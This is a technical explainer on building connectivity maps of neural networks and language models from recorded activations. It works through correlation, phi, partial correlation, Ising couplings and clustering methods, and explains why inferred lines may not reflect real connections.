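# Checking connectivity maps inferred from neural network activations against independent evidence

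## What is meant by a connection inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small calculations, each done by a unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer serve as inputs to later ones.

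Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models turn inputs into outputs, often map a neural network as a graph, with units as points and connections as lines. A connection may mean a weight between two units, a tendency for both to be active on the same inputs, or the effect that changing one has on the other. A map can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another. In an inferred map, the connections are estimated from recorded activations. The recordings alone cannot establish whether those connections are real, so the map needs to be checked against other kinds of evidence.

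### Units, layers and the residual stream

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in, so the stream is a running sum of the layers' contributions so far. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a research group that studies the insides of neural networks, credit the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

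A typical layer has two parts, attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much information to take from each earlier position, then adds the resulting mixture to the current position's stream. The MLP contains ordinary neurons and processes each position separately.

The neuron is the obvious unit for a connectivity map, but single neurons in language models tend to respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is called superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to reverse this spreading. It approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few active "features" from a very large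 set, and its training penalises both inaccurate approximations and using too many features at once. Many of the resulting features match something a person can name, such as a place or a programming construct.

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but instead of re-describing the activations at one point in the network, it takes the input of a component, usually an MLP, and reproduces that component's output. Because it replaces a step of the computation, a researcher can calculate how strongly one of its features drives another. However, the resulting map describes the replacement rather than the original network. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts.

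Ablation is the basic experiment on any of these units. The researcher sets a unit's activation to zero or another fixed value, lets the rest of the network run, and looks at what changed. The comparison is unusually clean because the network is software, so the researcher can run the same input through it twice, intervening only on that unit in the second run.

### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

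The vocabulary for the different kinds of connection comes from neuroscience. According to McIntosh (2010), the terms "functional connectivity" and "effective connectivity" first appeared in 1987, in work on electrical recordings from several cells at once, and researchers who scan whole brains later adopted them. Sporns (2007), in *Brain connectivity*, presents them alongside the older notion of anatomical wiring.

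**Structural connectivity** is a network's wiring. In a brain, this is the synapses and fibre bundles, while in an artificial network it is the architecture, which determines which units can send signals to which others, and the weights, which set the strength of each connection.

**Functional connectivity** is a statistical association between the activations of two units over a set of inputs. It has no direction, and a researcher can calculate it for any two units, whether or not a weight links them. It depends on the inputs as much as on the network, so a model's functional map may change when its inputs switch from poetry to legal contracts, even if its weights stay the same.

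**Effective connectivity** is the influence of one unit on another. In an artificial network, a researcher can measure it by changing one unit and recording how the other changes in response. It has a direction, so unit A can affect unit B without B affecting A.

Sporns notes that brain wiring, functional connectivity and effective connectivity also look different as tables with a row and a column for every unit. The table for brain wiring is mostly zeros. The table for functional connectivity is full and symmetric, so the entry for A and B is the same as the entry for B and A. The table for effective connectivity is also full, but it isn't symmetric.

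Neuroscientists do not entirely agree on what "effective connectivity" means. *Analyzing effective connectivity with fMRI* (Stephan and Friston, 2010) makes it depend on a model of the mechanism that produced the data. *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data* (Magrans de Abril, Yoshimoto and Doya, 2017) restricts it to the direct influence between two neurons, excluding influence that passes through other neurons. Both definitions suit researchers who mostly have to estimate influence from recordings. An ablation in an artificial network measures the total effect through every route, so that wider sense is the natural one here. The narrower sense matters when someone wants to claim that a line on the map is a direct link.

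A network of three units is enough to pull the meanings apart. Unit A feeds B and C, each with a weight of 1. No weight runs between B and C. Each of them also receives a private input that has nothing to do with A or with the other, and that varies exactly as much as A does. Suppose that the units simply add their inputs, so that

B = A + (private input of B)

C = A + (private input of C)

and let A have a variance of 1. Then B and C each have a variance of 2, half from A and half from the private input. The part they share is A, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/2, or 0.5. The covariance of A with B is also 1, and dividing by the two standard deviations, 1 and √2, gives a correlation of about 0.71.

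Now switch off B. C is still A plus its private input, exactly as before.

| Units | Weight from first to second | Correlation | Effect on the second of switching off the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.71 | B loses A's contribution |
| B and A | none | 0.71 | none |
| B and C | none | 0.5 | none |

A researcher who saw only the activations would find that all three pairs are correlated and could easily infer three connections. Two of these correspond to weights, though the correlations don't show their direction. The third does not, since no weight joins B and C and neither influences the other. Magrans de Abril and colleagues use the same situation, two neurons with common input from a third, as their example of a false positive.

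The correlation of 0.5 between B and C is real, and recording the network for a thousand times as long would only give a more precise estimate of it. It can be used to predict C from B, but it doesn't show that the two are directly connected. A threshold of 0.6 would drop the false connection between B and C and keep the true ones, but only because of the variances in this example. If the private inputs had a ninth of A's variance, the correlation of B with C would be 0.9, and the same threshold would keep the false connection.

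### Why anyone infers a map when the weights are on file

Neuroscientists infer wiring because they mostly cannot see it. Magrans de Abril and colleagues call it extremely laborious to verify every pair of neurons by anatomy or physiology. Researchers who study an artificial network can read every weight exactly from a file, so inferring its connections from activations can seem unnecessary.

Large language models have billions of weights, too many for anyone to interpret one at a time. The residual stream also links units to one another, so we can't make the problem manageable by treating most of them as unrelated.

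Suppose that an early unit, when active, adds a certain list of numbers to the stream; call that list d. A later unit responds to the stream in proportion to how well it matches another list, e. The strength of the direct link from the early unit to the later one is then the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed:

V = d · e

Researchers call V a virtual weight because it isn't stored in the file but is calculated from numbers that are. V is zero only if the two lists are exactly perpendicular. A stream with 256 entries has only 256 mutually perpendicular directions, and thousands or millions of features have to share it. So nearly every feature has some non-zero link to nearly every later one, whether or not the link is useful.

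In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a single-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They wrote out every link between its tokens, token positions, transcoder features and outputs separately, and got about 331 million virtual weights. Many of these were useless or harmful. For example, the largest direct link from the token "IN" to the output makes "utions" more likely as the next token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this link changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other links usually outweigh it. Turner and colleagues call such links interference weights, and regard them as a by-product of passing too many features through too narrow a residual stream.

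Some large virtual weights are meaningful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the same researchers found that the largest ones pointed to sensible continuations. But a virtual weight's size does not show whether it is meaningful. The researchers could delete the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output and barely increase prediction error, but about 100 million remained. They roughly estimated that keeping the best 2.4% would preserve nine-tenths of the total benefit, ignoring how deletions interact. That is still about 8 million virtual weights, more than the model's own weights, and the model is far too small to be of practical use.

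Weights also leave open which paths a given input uses. A link contributes to a later unit only in proportion to the activation at its source:

contribution = (activation of the source) × (weight of the link)

A link has no effect on a given input if its source is at zero, and most sources are at zero most of the time. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the figures are 30 million and 235. Connections also vary with the input because attention heads recompute for each text how much information to move from one token to another. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a model's computational graph, mostly from the early layers, can reconstruct the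 top of its list of likely next tokens. Which part can do this depends on the input as well as the weights.

Even researchers who start from the weights end up using activations. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many led to features with no clear relation to games. When they rescaled each weight by how often and how strongly the two features were active together, more of the top connections made sense. They also warn that some extremely small weights rose to the top of the new list because of the co-activation statistics.

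Others leave the weights out. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) run a text through a model, record the entries of a layer's hidden state at each token, and correlate every pair of entries. No weights run between entries of the same hidden state, so these connections are purely functional. Given only the correlations, a small trained network could estimate how well three small language models had predicted each text, accounting for about 90% of the variation.

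The roundworm *C. elegans* provides a biological parallel. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all the wiring between them. In *Generalizable Machine Learning in Neuroscience using Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Sapra and colleagues (2020) trained models to tell from neural activity whether a worm was crawling forwards or backwards. On worms from a separate study, a model that used the physical wiring was right 85.5% of the time and one that inferred its own graph from the activity was right 95.5% of the time, though the margins of error overlap. Training also shaped the inferred graph to suit the task, so the result is evidence that such a graph is useful for prediction, but not that its lines are real connections.

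### What rests on these maps

Researchers already use inferred maps to locate functions. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) draws on brain research to look for groups of neurons that act together and for the most important neurons within them. Zheng and colleagues tried two other uses, which they describe as proofs of concept. First, they pruned a model, removing units to save computation, by silencing those with the weakest correlations to the rest of a middle layer. Removing a tenth of that layer's units from a model with 1.5 billion weights lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 2.86%, and removing a quarter lowered it by 11.73%. Second, they trained a classifier to tell from the map whether the model's input text contained a true or a false answer. It beat comparable methods that use activations directly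 by up to 9.73%.

How much a false line matters depends on what the map is used for. A detector needs only a pattern that accompanies false answers, so the correlation between B and C can work as well as a real link, at least until the detector meets texts where the pattern no longer holds. Errors matter more in pruning and in locating a function, because people then act on the units themselves. Someone who trusts the triangle and wants to change C may work on B, which will have no effect on C. In pruning, a missing line can also do harm, because a unit that correlates with little else looks expendable on the map, and removing it makes the model worse if the output depends on it.

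## How a connectivity map is computed from activations

To build an inferred map, researchers choose the units and inputs, record the activations, score every pair of units, discard the weak scores, and sort what remains into groups. Each step leaves room for judgement, so two careful teams can get quite different maps from the same model.

### Units, inputs and recordings

Papers also differ in what they call a "neuron". *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) maps the neurons inside each MLP. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu and colleagues) maps the numbers that each MLP adds to the residual stream. The small language model GPT-2 has 768 of these numbers in each of its 12 layers, or 9,216 in all. Each is a weighted sum over thousands of the MLP's inner neurons, so a map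 of these sums has no entries in common with a map of the inner neurons.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups among a sparse autoencoder's 32,768 features, which form about 537 million pairs.

The researcher then runs the model on a set of texts and stores the activations in a table, with a row for each unit and usually a column for each token. Some researchers use one column per text instead, which requires combining each unit's activations across the text into one number. Yu and colleagues do this by averaging the absolute value of a neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. They then rescale the values so that every neuron has the same typical level and spread.

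Image models need pooling too, because a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in an image and returns a whole grid of activations. Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, list three ways to reduce the grid to one number: its largest value, its mean, or the mean of its squares. Suppose a grid has 100 positions. The filter gives 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere for the first image, and 1 everywhere for the second. The first image then activates the filter ten times as strongly as the second if we use the largest value, one-tenth as strongly if we use the mean, and equally strongly if we use the mean of squares.

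### Scoring every pair

**Pearson correlation** is the most common score, and the one behind the 0.5 and 0.71 of the three-unit example. For two units with activations x and y,

r = covariance of x and y / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

where the covariance is the average, over tokens, of (x − mean of x) × (y − mean of y). The result runs from −1 to 1. Wu and colleagues take its absolute value, so two units that always move in opposite directions get as strong a line as two that move together.

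A few extreme tokens can dominate a Pearson correlation. Suppose one unit has activations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 on five tokens, and another has 3, 1, 4, 2 and 100. Their correlation is zero over the first four tokens but above 0.999 over all five.

**Squared Spearman correlation** limits this problem by replacing each activation with its rank. The ranks here are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, and their Pearson correlation is 0.5. Squaring gives 0.25, the share of the variation in one unit's ranks that a linear fit to the other's ranks explains. The measure also detects any steadily rising relationship, even a sharply curved one. But squaring discards the sign, and ranking helps less with sparse autoencoder features because their activations are tied at zero on most tokens.

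**The phi coefficient** suits features that are either on or off. It is the Pearson correlation of two lists of ones and zeros, and four counts are enough to calculate it. Suppose two features, F and G, each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens and fire together on 50.

| | G on | G off |
|---|---|---|
| F on | 50 | 50 |
| F off | 50 | 9,850 |

Phi multiplies the two counts where the features agree, subtracts the product of the two where they differ, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

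φ = (50 × 9,850 − 50 × 50) / √(100 × 9,900 × 100 × 9,900) = 490,000 / 990,000 ≈ 0.49

If the features were unrelated, they would fire together on about one token, so 50 is a strong association.

Phi is harder to interpret when one feature is much more common than the other. Suppose that G fires 1,000 times instead, and that F never fires without it. Phi is only 0.30, even though the one-way dependence is perfect. A threshold of 0.4 would drop this pair and keep the pair that overlaps half the time.

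**Partial correlation** measures the association between two units that remains after accounting for all the other recorded units. The researcher puts the covariances of all the units in a matrix and inverts it. Calling the inverse R, Magrans de Abril and colleagues give the partial correlation of units i and j as

PC = −R(i,j) / √(R(i,i) × R(j,j))

In the three-unit example, where A feeds both B and C, the inverse has a zero in the entry for B and C, so their partial correlation is 0. The partial correlations of A with B and of A with C are both about 0.58. Using partial correlations therefore removes the false connection between B and C and keeps the two true ones, but only because the researcher recorded A. Without A's activations, the partial correlation of B and C would be 0.5, the same as before.

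The method also needs more tokens than units, because otherwise the matrix has no inverse. A partial correlation of zero guarantees that two units are independent given the rest only if the activations follow a normal distribution. Sparse features are zero most of the time, so their distribution is far from normal.

**Ising couplings** come from a model that physicists developed for magnets, and do a similar job for units that are on or off. Bhalla and colleagues write +1 for an active feature and −1 for an inactive one, and give each pattern s of active and inactive features a probability

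P(s) ∝ exp( Σ h(i) s(i) + Σ J(i,j) s(i) s(j) )

where the first sum runs over features and the second over pairs. The number h(i) accounts for how often feature i fires. The coupling J(i,j) is positive if the two features tend to be in the same state, given the states of all the others, and negative if they tend to be in opposite states.

Fitting this model exactly means summing over every possible pattern, and 300 features have more patterns than the observable universe has atoms. The usual shortcut is to fit one logistic regression per unit, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Each regression predicts whether a unit is on from the states of all the others:

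P(i is on) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 (h(i) + Σ J(i,j) s(j))))

The fitted coefficients are twice the couplings. Each pair of units has two coupling estimates, one from each unit's regression, and the researcher can average them. Researchers often add a penalty that sets weak couplings to exactly zero, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer connections on the map.

Couplings can reveal that two features fire together less often than chance predicts, even when the features are so rare that phi stays close to zero. For two features considered alone, the coupling is a quarter of the natural logarithm of (50 × 9,850) / (50 × 50), or about 1.32 for the pair in the table. In ten million tokens, two features that fire 100,000 times each would coincide about 1,000 times by chance. If they coincide only 10 times, their phi is −0.01, too weak to pass any ordinary threshold, but their coupling is about −1.16, nearly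 as large in magnitude as the first pair's.

Sparse autoencoders often spread one continuous concept, such as the day of the week, over several features that each cover part of the range and are seldom active at the same time. Bhalla and colleagues compared five scores for relating such features, using three features each for colours, days and temperatures. Ising couplings and a simpler score, the probability that one feature is active given that the other is, separated the three concepts most cleanly. Pearson correlation and the similarity of the features' directions failed to separate them. However, nine features picked with the help of labels are weak evidence for how the scores rank in general. The researchers regard grouping features this way as a workaround, because features that respond to several unrelated things make the couplings less distinct.

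### How inputs and pooling change the scores

Features can correlate because the inputs mix different kinds of text. Suppose a tenth of the tokens are computer code, and two features each fire on half of the code tokens, independently of each other, and never on anything else. Their phi is 0 within the code but 0.47 over the whole collection, almost the same as for the pair in the table. A researcher would therefore draw a strong line between them after recording a broad mixture of text, but no line after recording only code.

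Pooling can have an even larger effect. Suppose one feature fires on opening brackets and another on closing brackets, in a collection of 100 texts with 100 tokens each. Half of the texts contain two pairs of brackets, and the rest contain none. Each feature fires on 100 of the 10,000 tokens, but the two never fire on the same token, so phi is −0.01. If a feature instead counts as active in a text when it fires there at least once, both features are active in the same 50 texts, and phi is 1.

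Both results are correct. The token-level score describes what happens at a single step of the model's processing, while the text-level score describes which features appear in the same documents. Because the two scores would give opposite maps, a claim that features co-activate means little unless the researcher says whether co-activation was measured over tokens or over texts.

### Choosing a threshold

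Almost every pair of units gets a non-zero score, so the researcher usually has to decide which pairs to connect on the map. For example, six units might form two groups of three. Every pair within a group correlates at 0.6, one pair across the groups correlates at 0.3, and the remaining pairs are close to zero. A threshold of 0.5 gives two separate triangles, 0.2 gives a single connected network, and 0.7 gives a map with no lines.

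Some analysts set a minimum score, and others keep a fixed share of the lines, such as the strongest 1%. Keeping a fixed share makes maps easier to compare, because they all have the same number of lines, but it produces a map even from pure noise. A minimum score can let many lines through by chance when there are many pairs. Over 10,000 independent tokens, the correlation of two unrelated units is typically within about 0.01 of zero, but with 537 million pairs, about 1.4 million would pass a threshold of 0.03 by chance. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real scatter is wider.

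Magrans de Abril and colleagues describe a way to set the threshold from the data. The researcher scrambles the recordings to destroy any relationship between units, recomputes all the scores, and keeps only the original scores that are too large to have plausibly come from scrambled recordings. This guards against chance correlations, but not against real correlations caused by something other than a connection.

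Wu and colleagues avoid choosing a single threshold by using persistent homology, which tracks how the pieces and loops of a graph appear and merge as the threshold moves through its whole range. They used the result to decide when to stop training image classifiers. This works for comparing whole networks, but anyone who wants to know whether two particular units are connected still has to choose a threshold.

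### Finding communities

A community is a group of units more strongly connected to one another than to the rest of the map. In the six-unit example, with the threshold at 0.2, the obvious communities are the two triangles joined by a single line, but real maps are too large to sort into communities by eye.

**Spectral clustering** gives each unit a position such that strongly connected units end up close together. For one coordinate x, the method looks for values that make

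Σ (strength of the line between i and j) × (x(i) − x(j))²

as small as possible, while ruling out the useless answer in which every unit has the same value. The solutions are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the line strengths. If the seven lines of the example all have equal strength, the best coordinate puts the units at 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1. The two units that carry the joining line sit nearest the middle, and the sign separates the triangles. For larger maps the method uses several coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the units by position.

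The analyst has to choose how many communities to find. If the analyst sets the number to three in the example, the method will return three, even though the graph shows no evidence of a third. The analyst also decides how to turn scores into line strengths. Negative scores need special care because the formula is designed to pull two units together when the line between them is stronger.

**Modularity maximisation** does not need the number in advance. It compares the lines inside each community with the number to expect if the lines were rearranged at random and every unit kept as many as it had:

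Q = Σ [ (lines inside the community / all lines) − γ × (line ends in the community / all line ends)² ]

The sum runs over communities, and γ, called the resolution, is usually 1. Each triangle contains 3 of the 7 lines and 7 of the 14 line ends, so splitting the graph into triangles gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Treating all six units as one community gives Q = 0. An algorithm tries many groupings and keeps the one with the highest Q.

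The number of communities still depends on the resolution, γ. If γ is below 2/7, the two triangles score better as a single community, and high values favour many small groups. Finding communities isn't evidence that they are real, because searching enough groupings can find one with a positive Q even in a random graph.

Results also depend on the algorithm used to group the neurons. Yu and colleagues used each of six methods to divide the neurons of a model with three billion weights into five groups, then predicted the subject of unseen texts from the average activation of each group. With the same type of classifier, accuracy ranged from 36% for spectral clustering to 56% for their own method.

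### Functional networks from independent component analysis

It is possible to find groups of units without scoring pairs at all. Neuroscientists often use independent component analysis (ICA) to divide brain scans into "functional networks", sets of regions whose activity rises and falls together. Liu and colleagues applied it to three language models. ICA treats the recordings as a mixture of hidden signals:

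activation of unit i at token t = Σ (weight of unit i in signal k) × (value of signal k at token t)

where the sum runs over the signals. The algorithm first removes all linear correlation from the recordings. Then it looks for signals whose values are as far as possible from a bell-shaped distribution. Mixing independent signals tends to produce a bell shape, so moving away from one helps to undo the mixing. Liu and colleagues call the units with large weights in a signal a functional network. The analyst chooses the number of signals and how large a weight must be, and one unit can belong to several networks.

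The researchers offer two kinds of evidence that the networks are real. One is that the networks recur. The researchers extracted ten template networks from 100 texts together, then analysed 100 other texts one at a time and counted how many of the new networks resembled a template. Two networks counted as similar if the number of units in both, divided by the number in either, was more than 0.2. Two networks of 30 units that share 10 would just miss this cut-off, which the researchers based on experience with brain scans and on how similar such networks look.

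Across four kinds of text, the matches total 2,716 for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen2.5-3B and 19 for ChatGLM3-6B, the largest of the three models. GPT-2's counts range from 294 on news to 1,021 on code. Liu and colleagues suggest that functions are divided more finely in larger models, so ten signals are too few to capture them. That may be right, but 19 matches would also be unsurprising if ChatGLM3-6B had no stable networks of this kind.

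The other evidence comes from silencing the networks. A version of GPT-2 trained to classify news stories was 86.1% accurate. Silencing one network of 36 units reduced its accuracy to 57.5%, but silencing any one of six others reduced it by less than 2.5 percentage points. Silencing all ten networks, which together contain under 2% of the units, reduced accuracy to 55.6%, while silencing a random 15% of the units reduced it only to 84.9%.

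ICA found units that GPT-2 depends on, but it is less clear whether they matter as networks. ICA may simply pick out units with unusually large activations, which are rare in a random sample. A fairer comparison would use random sets of equally active units.

The results for Qwen2.5-3B are harder to interpret. With ten networks silenced, it scored zero on five of seven tests, including some with only two possible answers, where guessing would be right about half the time. The model had evidently stopped giving usable answers, so we can learn little from these scores about what any particular network does.

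Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the units in the networks and silencing the rest. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, GPT-2 kept its full accuracy of 77.8% with the 2,109 units found by requesting 256 signals. Requesting 512 signals gave only 1,409 units, and accuracy was 60.9%. The number of signals requested therefore affects which units look important, but not in a consistent direction.

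### Grouping neurons and texts together

Yu and colleagues group the neurons and the texts at the same time. Each of their modules pairs a set of neurons with a set of texts on which those neurons are especially active, and every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module. The method looks for the division with the highest value of

(average activation inside the modules) × (balance of the module sizes)

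A module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. The balance is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, which falls sharply if any module is tiny. Without the balance factor, the method can produce one huge module and many very small ones, so the fairly even module sizes in the results are partly due to the formula. Starting from a rough grouping, the algorithm moves each neuron to the module where it raises the total most, then does the same for each text, and repeats until no neuron or text moves. The analyst chooses the number of modules, and Yu and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20.

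The study used 8,400 texts in seven categories, such as coding, translation and ethics, and included only texts that clearly fit one category. This selection probably makes the modules look more separate than they would on ordinary text, where a request may involve mathematics, code and English prose at once.

As evidence, Yu and colleagues show a chart in which each set of neurons is most active on its own set of texts. The algorithm chose both sets to produce this pattern, so the chart mainly confirms that the algorithm worked as designed. A better test used 1,400 texts that were not used to form the modules. For a model with seven billion weights and 15 modules, a simple classifier could identify a text's category from the average activation of each module 82.4% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. However, groups formed by k-means, a standard clustering method, gave 79.1%.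 The module averages clearly carry information about the category, but so do the averages from a rather different grouping, and Yu and colleagues do not report a comparison with random groups.

To name the modules, the researchers gave a language model the texts that activated each one most and asked what the texts had in common. With five modules, one was named "Short, Direct Queries" and another described text in languages other than English, so the groups reflect the form of a request as well as its subject. With 20 modules, the programming module from the ten-module version split into more specialised ones. The researchers take this as a sign of hierarchy inside the model, but dividing the same neurons into more groups would have split at least one module anyway. They did not silence any modules, so their results don't show whether the model needs its "programming" neurons to write code.

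## Why correlated units need not be connected, and connected units need not correlate

Suppose that a map joins two units because their activations correlate at 0.6. To conclude that one unit feeds the other, a researcher has to assume four things:

1. The correlation is not an accident of the texts in the sample.
2. It arises inside the network, rather than in the data.
3. It runs along a path from one unit to the other, rather than from a source that feeds both.
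4. The path is direct, with no other unit on the way.

Collecting more text helps only with the first assumption, because the other three can fail even when the researcher knows the correlation exactly. A missing line on the map isn't reliable evidence that two units are unconnected either, since connected units may not correlate at all.

### Accidents of sampling

Researchers can run a model on as much text as they like, so chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. The main danger is overestimating how much they have recorded, because neighbouring tokens tend to concern the same subject and many units change slowly. Suppose that one unit's activation correlates at a from one token to the next, at a² two tokens apart, and so on, and that another's does the same with b. If the two units are unrelated, N tokens are worth about

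N × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent ones. With a and b both at 0.9, 10,000 tokens are worth about 1,050, and the typical chance correlation rises from 0.01 to 0.03.

Slow change also affects the test in which a researcher scrambles the recordings to estimate the scores expected by chance. Scrambling individual tokens destroys the slow change along with any relationship between the units, so the scrambled scores lie too close to zero and too many of the original scores look significant. Pairing one unit's activations on one text with the other unit's activations on a different text is safer because it preserves the order within each text.

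### Correlations that come from the data

Units can inherit a correlation from their inputs. The clearest case is a layer whose units only add up weighted inputs:

h = Wx

Here x is the list of inputs, h is the list of activations, and each row of the matrix W holds one unit's weights. Subtracting the averages from both sides gives h − mean(h) = W(x − mean(x)). The covariance matrix of h is the average of this list multiplied by itself, one copy as a column and the other as a row. The weights are the same for every input, so they can move outside the average:

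Cov(h) = W Σ Wᵀ

In this formula Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The covariance of two units is a sum over every pair of inputs. Each term in the sum is the product of the first unit's weight on one input, the second unit's weight on the other, and the covariance of the two inputs. The covariance of two units therefore depends on both the weights and the data, and we can't tell from it alone how much comes from either.

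For example, suppose one unit has input weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), so each copies a different input. If the two inputs correlate at 0.8, so do the units. The units share no inputs, so their correlation comes entirely from the data.

Whitening the inputs, which makes them uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1, removes the correlation that units inherit from them. Σ then drops out of the formula, leaving Cov(h) = WWᵀ. The covariance of two units is now found by multiplying their weight lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives zero for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

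Whitening can also reveal correlations that are absent on the original data. If the second unit has the weights (0.8, −1) instead, it shares an input with the first, but their covariance on the original data is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. On whitened data they correlate at 0.62, but this correlation still comes from the shared input, not from a connection between the two units.

Whitening is hard to use with language models because text without any associations between words would no longer be language. A researcher can instead whiten the inputs to a single layer, or calculate WWᵀ directly from the weights. However, whitening removes only linear associations, and the remaining ones can still produce correlations after a non-linear step.

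Bhalla and colleagues separate two reasons why features of a sparse autoencoder fire together. In structural co-activation, the features represent one concept together, such as several features that cover the range of temperatures. In correlational co-occurrence, they represent different concepts that tend to appear together in text, as features for doctors and hospitals might. Counts of how often features fire together include both kinds, and features that fire on almost everything dominate these counts. No weights run between the features of one sparse autoencoder, so "structural" does not refer to wiring.

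Features that represent the same concept don't always fire together. When each feature covers its own part of the concept's range, as with the days of the week, their Ising couplings are strongly negative. When a small set of features jointly describes the whole range, the couplings are mostly positive. Redundant, overlapping features have a mixture of positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups with strong couplings of either sign.

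Ising couplings should remove associations that pass through a third feature, but they may not remove those that come from direct co-occurrence. If salt and pepper appear together in recipes and no other feature accounts for it, their features will have a positive coupling. A feature for recipes and one for court judgments will have a negative coupling because few texts are both. For two features considered alone, the coupling depends only on how often both are active, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is, and different causes can produce the same counts.

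The couplings therefore need independent evidence. In a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the method recovered groups the researchers already knew about, for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group concerned with measurement error and imprecision in science, which they interpret as a scale of uncertainty. But phrases about imprecision also tend to appear in the same scientific texts, so strong couplings could reflect either such a scale or this co-occurrence. The evidence is better for colours and temperatures, because the model's predictions changed smoothly when the researchers gradually moved its activations from one value to another.

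### Common sources and indirect paths

In the opening example of three units, B and C correlated because A fed both. Many published maps can contain only this general kind of correlation. Neurons in the same MLP layer, like the entries of one hidden state, are computed in parallel, so they cannot influence one another during a single pass through the network. The groups that Yu and colleagues found may usefully describe which neurons vary together, but they do not show that one neuron influences another.

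In a map that spans several layers, one unit may influence another, and the order of the layers shows the direction of that influence. Neuroscientists often lack this information. Magrans de Abril and colleagues point out that a slow recording can make neurons that fire in sequence appear to fire at the same time.

The path between two layers may still be indirect. Suppose that A feeds B and B feeds C:

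B = A + e

C = B + f

Here e and f are private inputs, unrelated to A or to each other, and A, e and f all have variance 1. A and C correlate at 0.58, although no weight joins them. Switching off A does change C, so a line between them would correctly show an influence but wrongly imply a direct connection. Someone who wants to stop that influence without touching A has to find B. This can be difficult in a deep network, where three intermediate layers of 1,000 units each give a billion routes through one unit per layer, before counting routes that skip a layer.

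### Connections that leave no correlation

If a network has several paths between two units, their effects can cancel. Let A feed B as before, but now let both A and B feed C, with opposite signs:

B = A + e

C = A − B + f

Substituting the first equation into the second gives C = f − e. A cancels out, so A and C are uncorrelated even though a weight of 1 connects them. The other two pairs do correlate, A with B at 0.71 and B with C at −0.5, so a correlation map shows only two of the three connections.

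Switching off A would not reveal the missing connection either, because B would fall by the amount A had contributed and C would stay at f − e. To see A's direct effect on C, the researcher has to hold B fixed while changing A.

Random weights are unlikely to cancel exactly, but a map with a threshold can miss a connection even when they cancel only partly. If B's weight in the second equation is −0.9 instead of −1, A and C correlate at only 0.07. Similar problems occur in recordings of living neurons. *Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals* warns that if a neuron receives excitatory and inhibitory inputs at the same time, an inference method may miss both connections.

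A more ordinary reason for a weak correlation is that a unit has many inputs. If a unit adds up 1,000 independent inputs with equal variances and equal weights, its correlation with each is only about 0.03. A correlation threshold of 0.5 would remove all 1,000 connections, although the inputs together fully determine the unit's activation.

A connection also produces no correlation if its source never varies. A unit that is equally active on every token always adds the same amount to its target, and correlation measures only what changes. Magrans de Abril and colleagues mention two related cases in the brain, where a source neuron is inactive or other neurons inhibit the target too strongly for it to respond. Similarly, if an artificial unit replaces negative sums with zero and its other inputs keep the sum far below zero, a change in one source has no effect on its output.

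Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, make a similar distinction for sparse autoencoders, between how two features could interact and how they do interact on real data. They define the effective interference of two features as

I = ρ × π × M

where ρ measures how far the features' directions overlap, π is the share of tokens on which both are active, and M is the average product of their activations on those tokens. Two features can overlap heavily and still have no effective interference because they are never active together. The average also hides differences in timing. With an overlap of 0.5, features that coincide on 1% of tokens with an average product of 4 have an interference of 0.02. So do features that coincide on 0.01% of tokens with an average product of 400. A researcher who wants to find rare but powerful interactions therefore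 needs the separate factors. The same goes for totals over many pairs, where large positive and negative interactions can cancel. Costa and Tolooshams measure interactions within the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, so their formula does not give the strength of connections in the original model.

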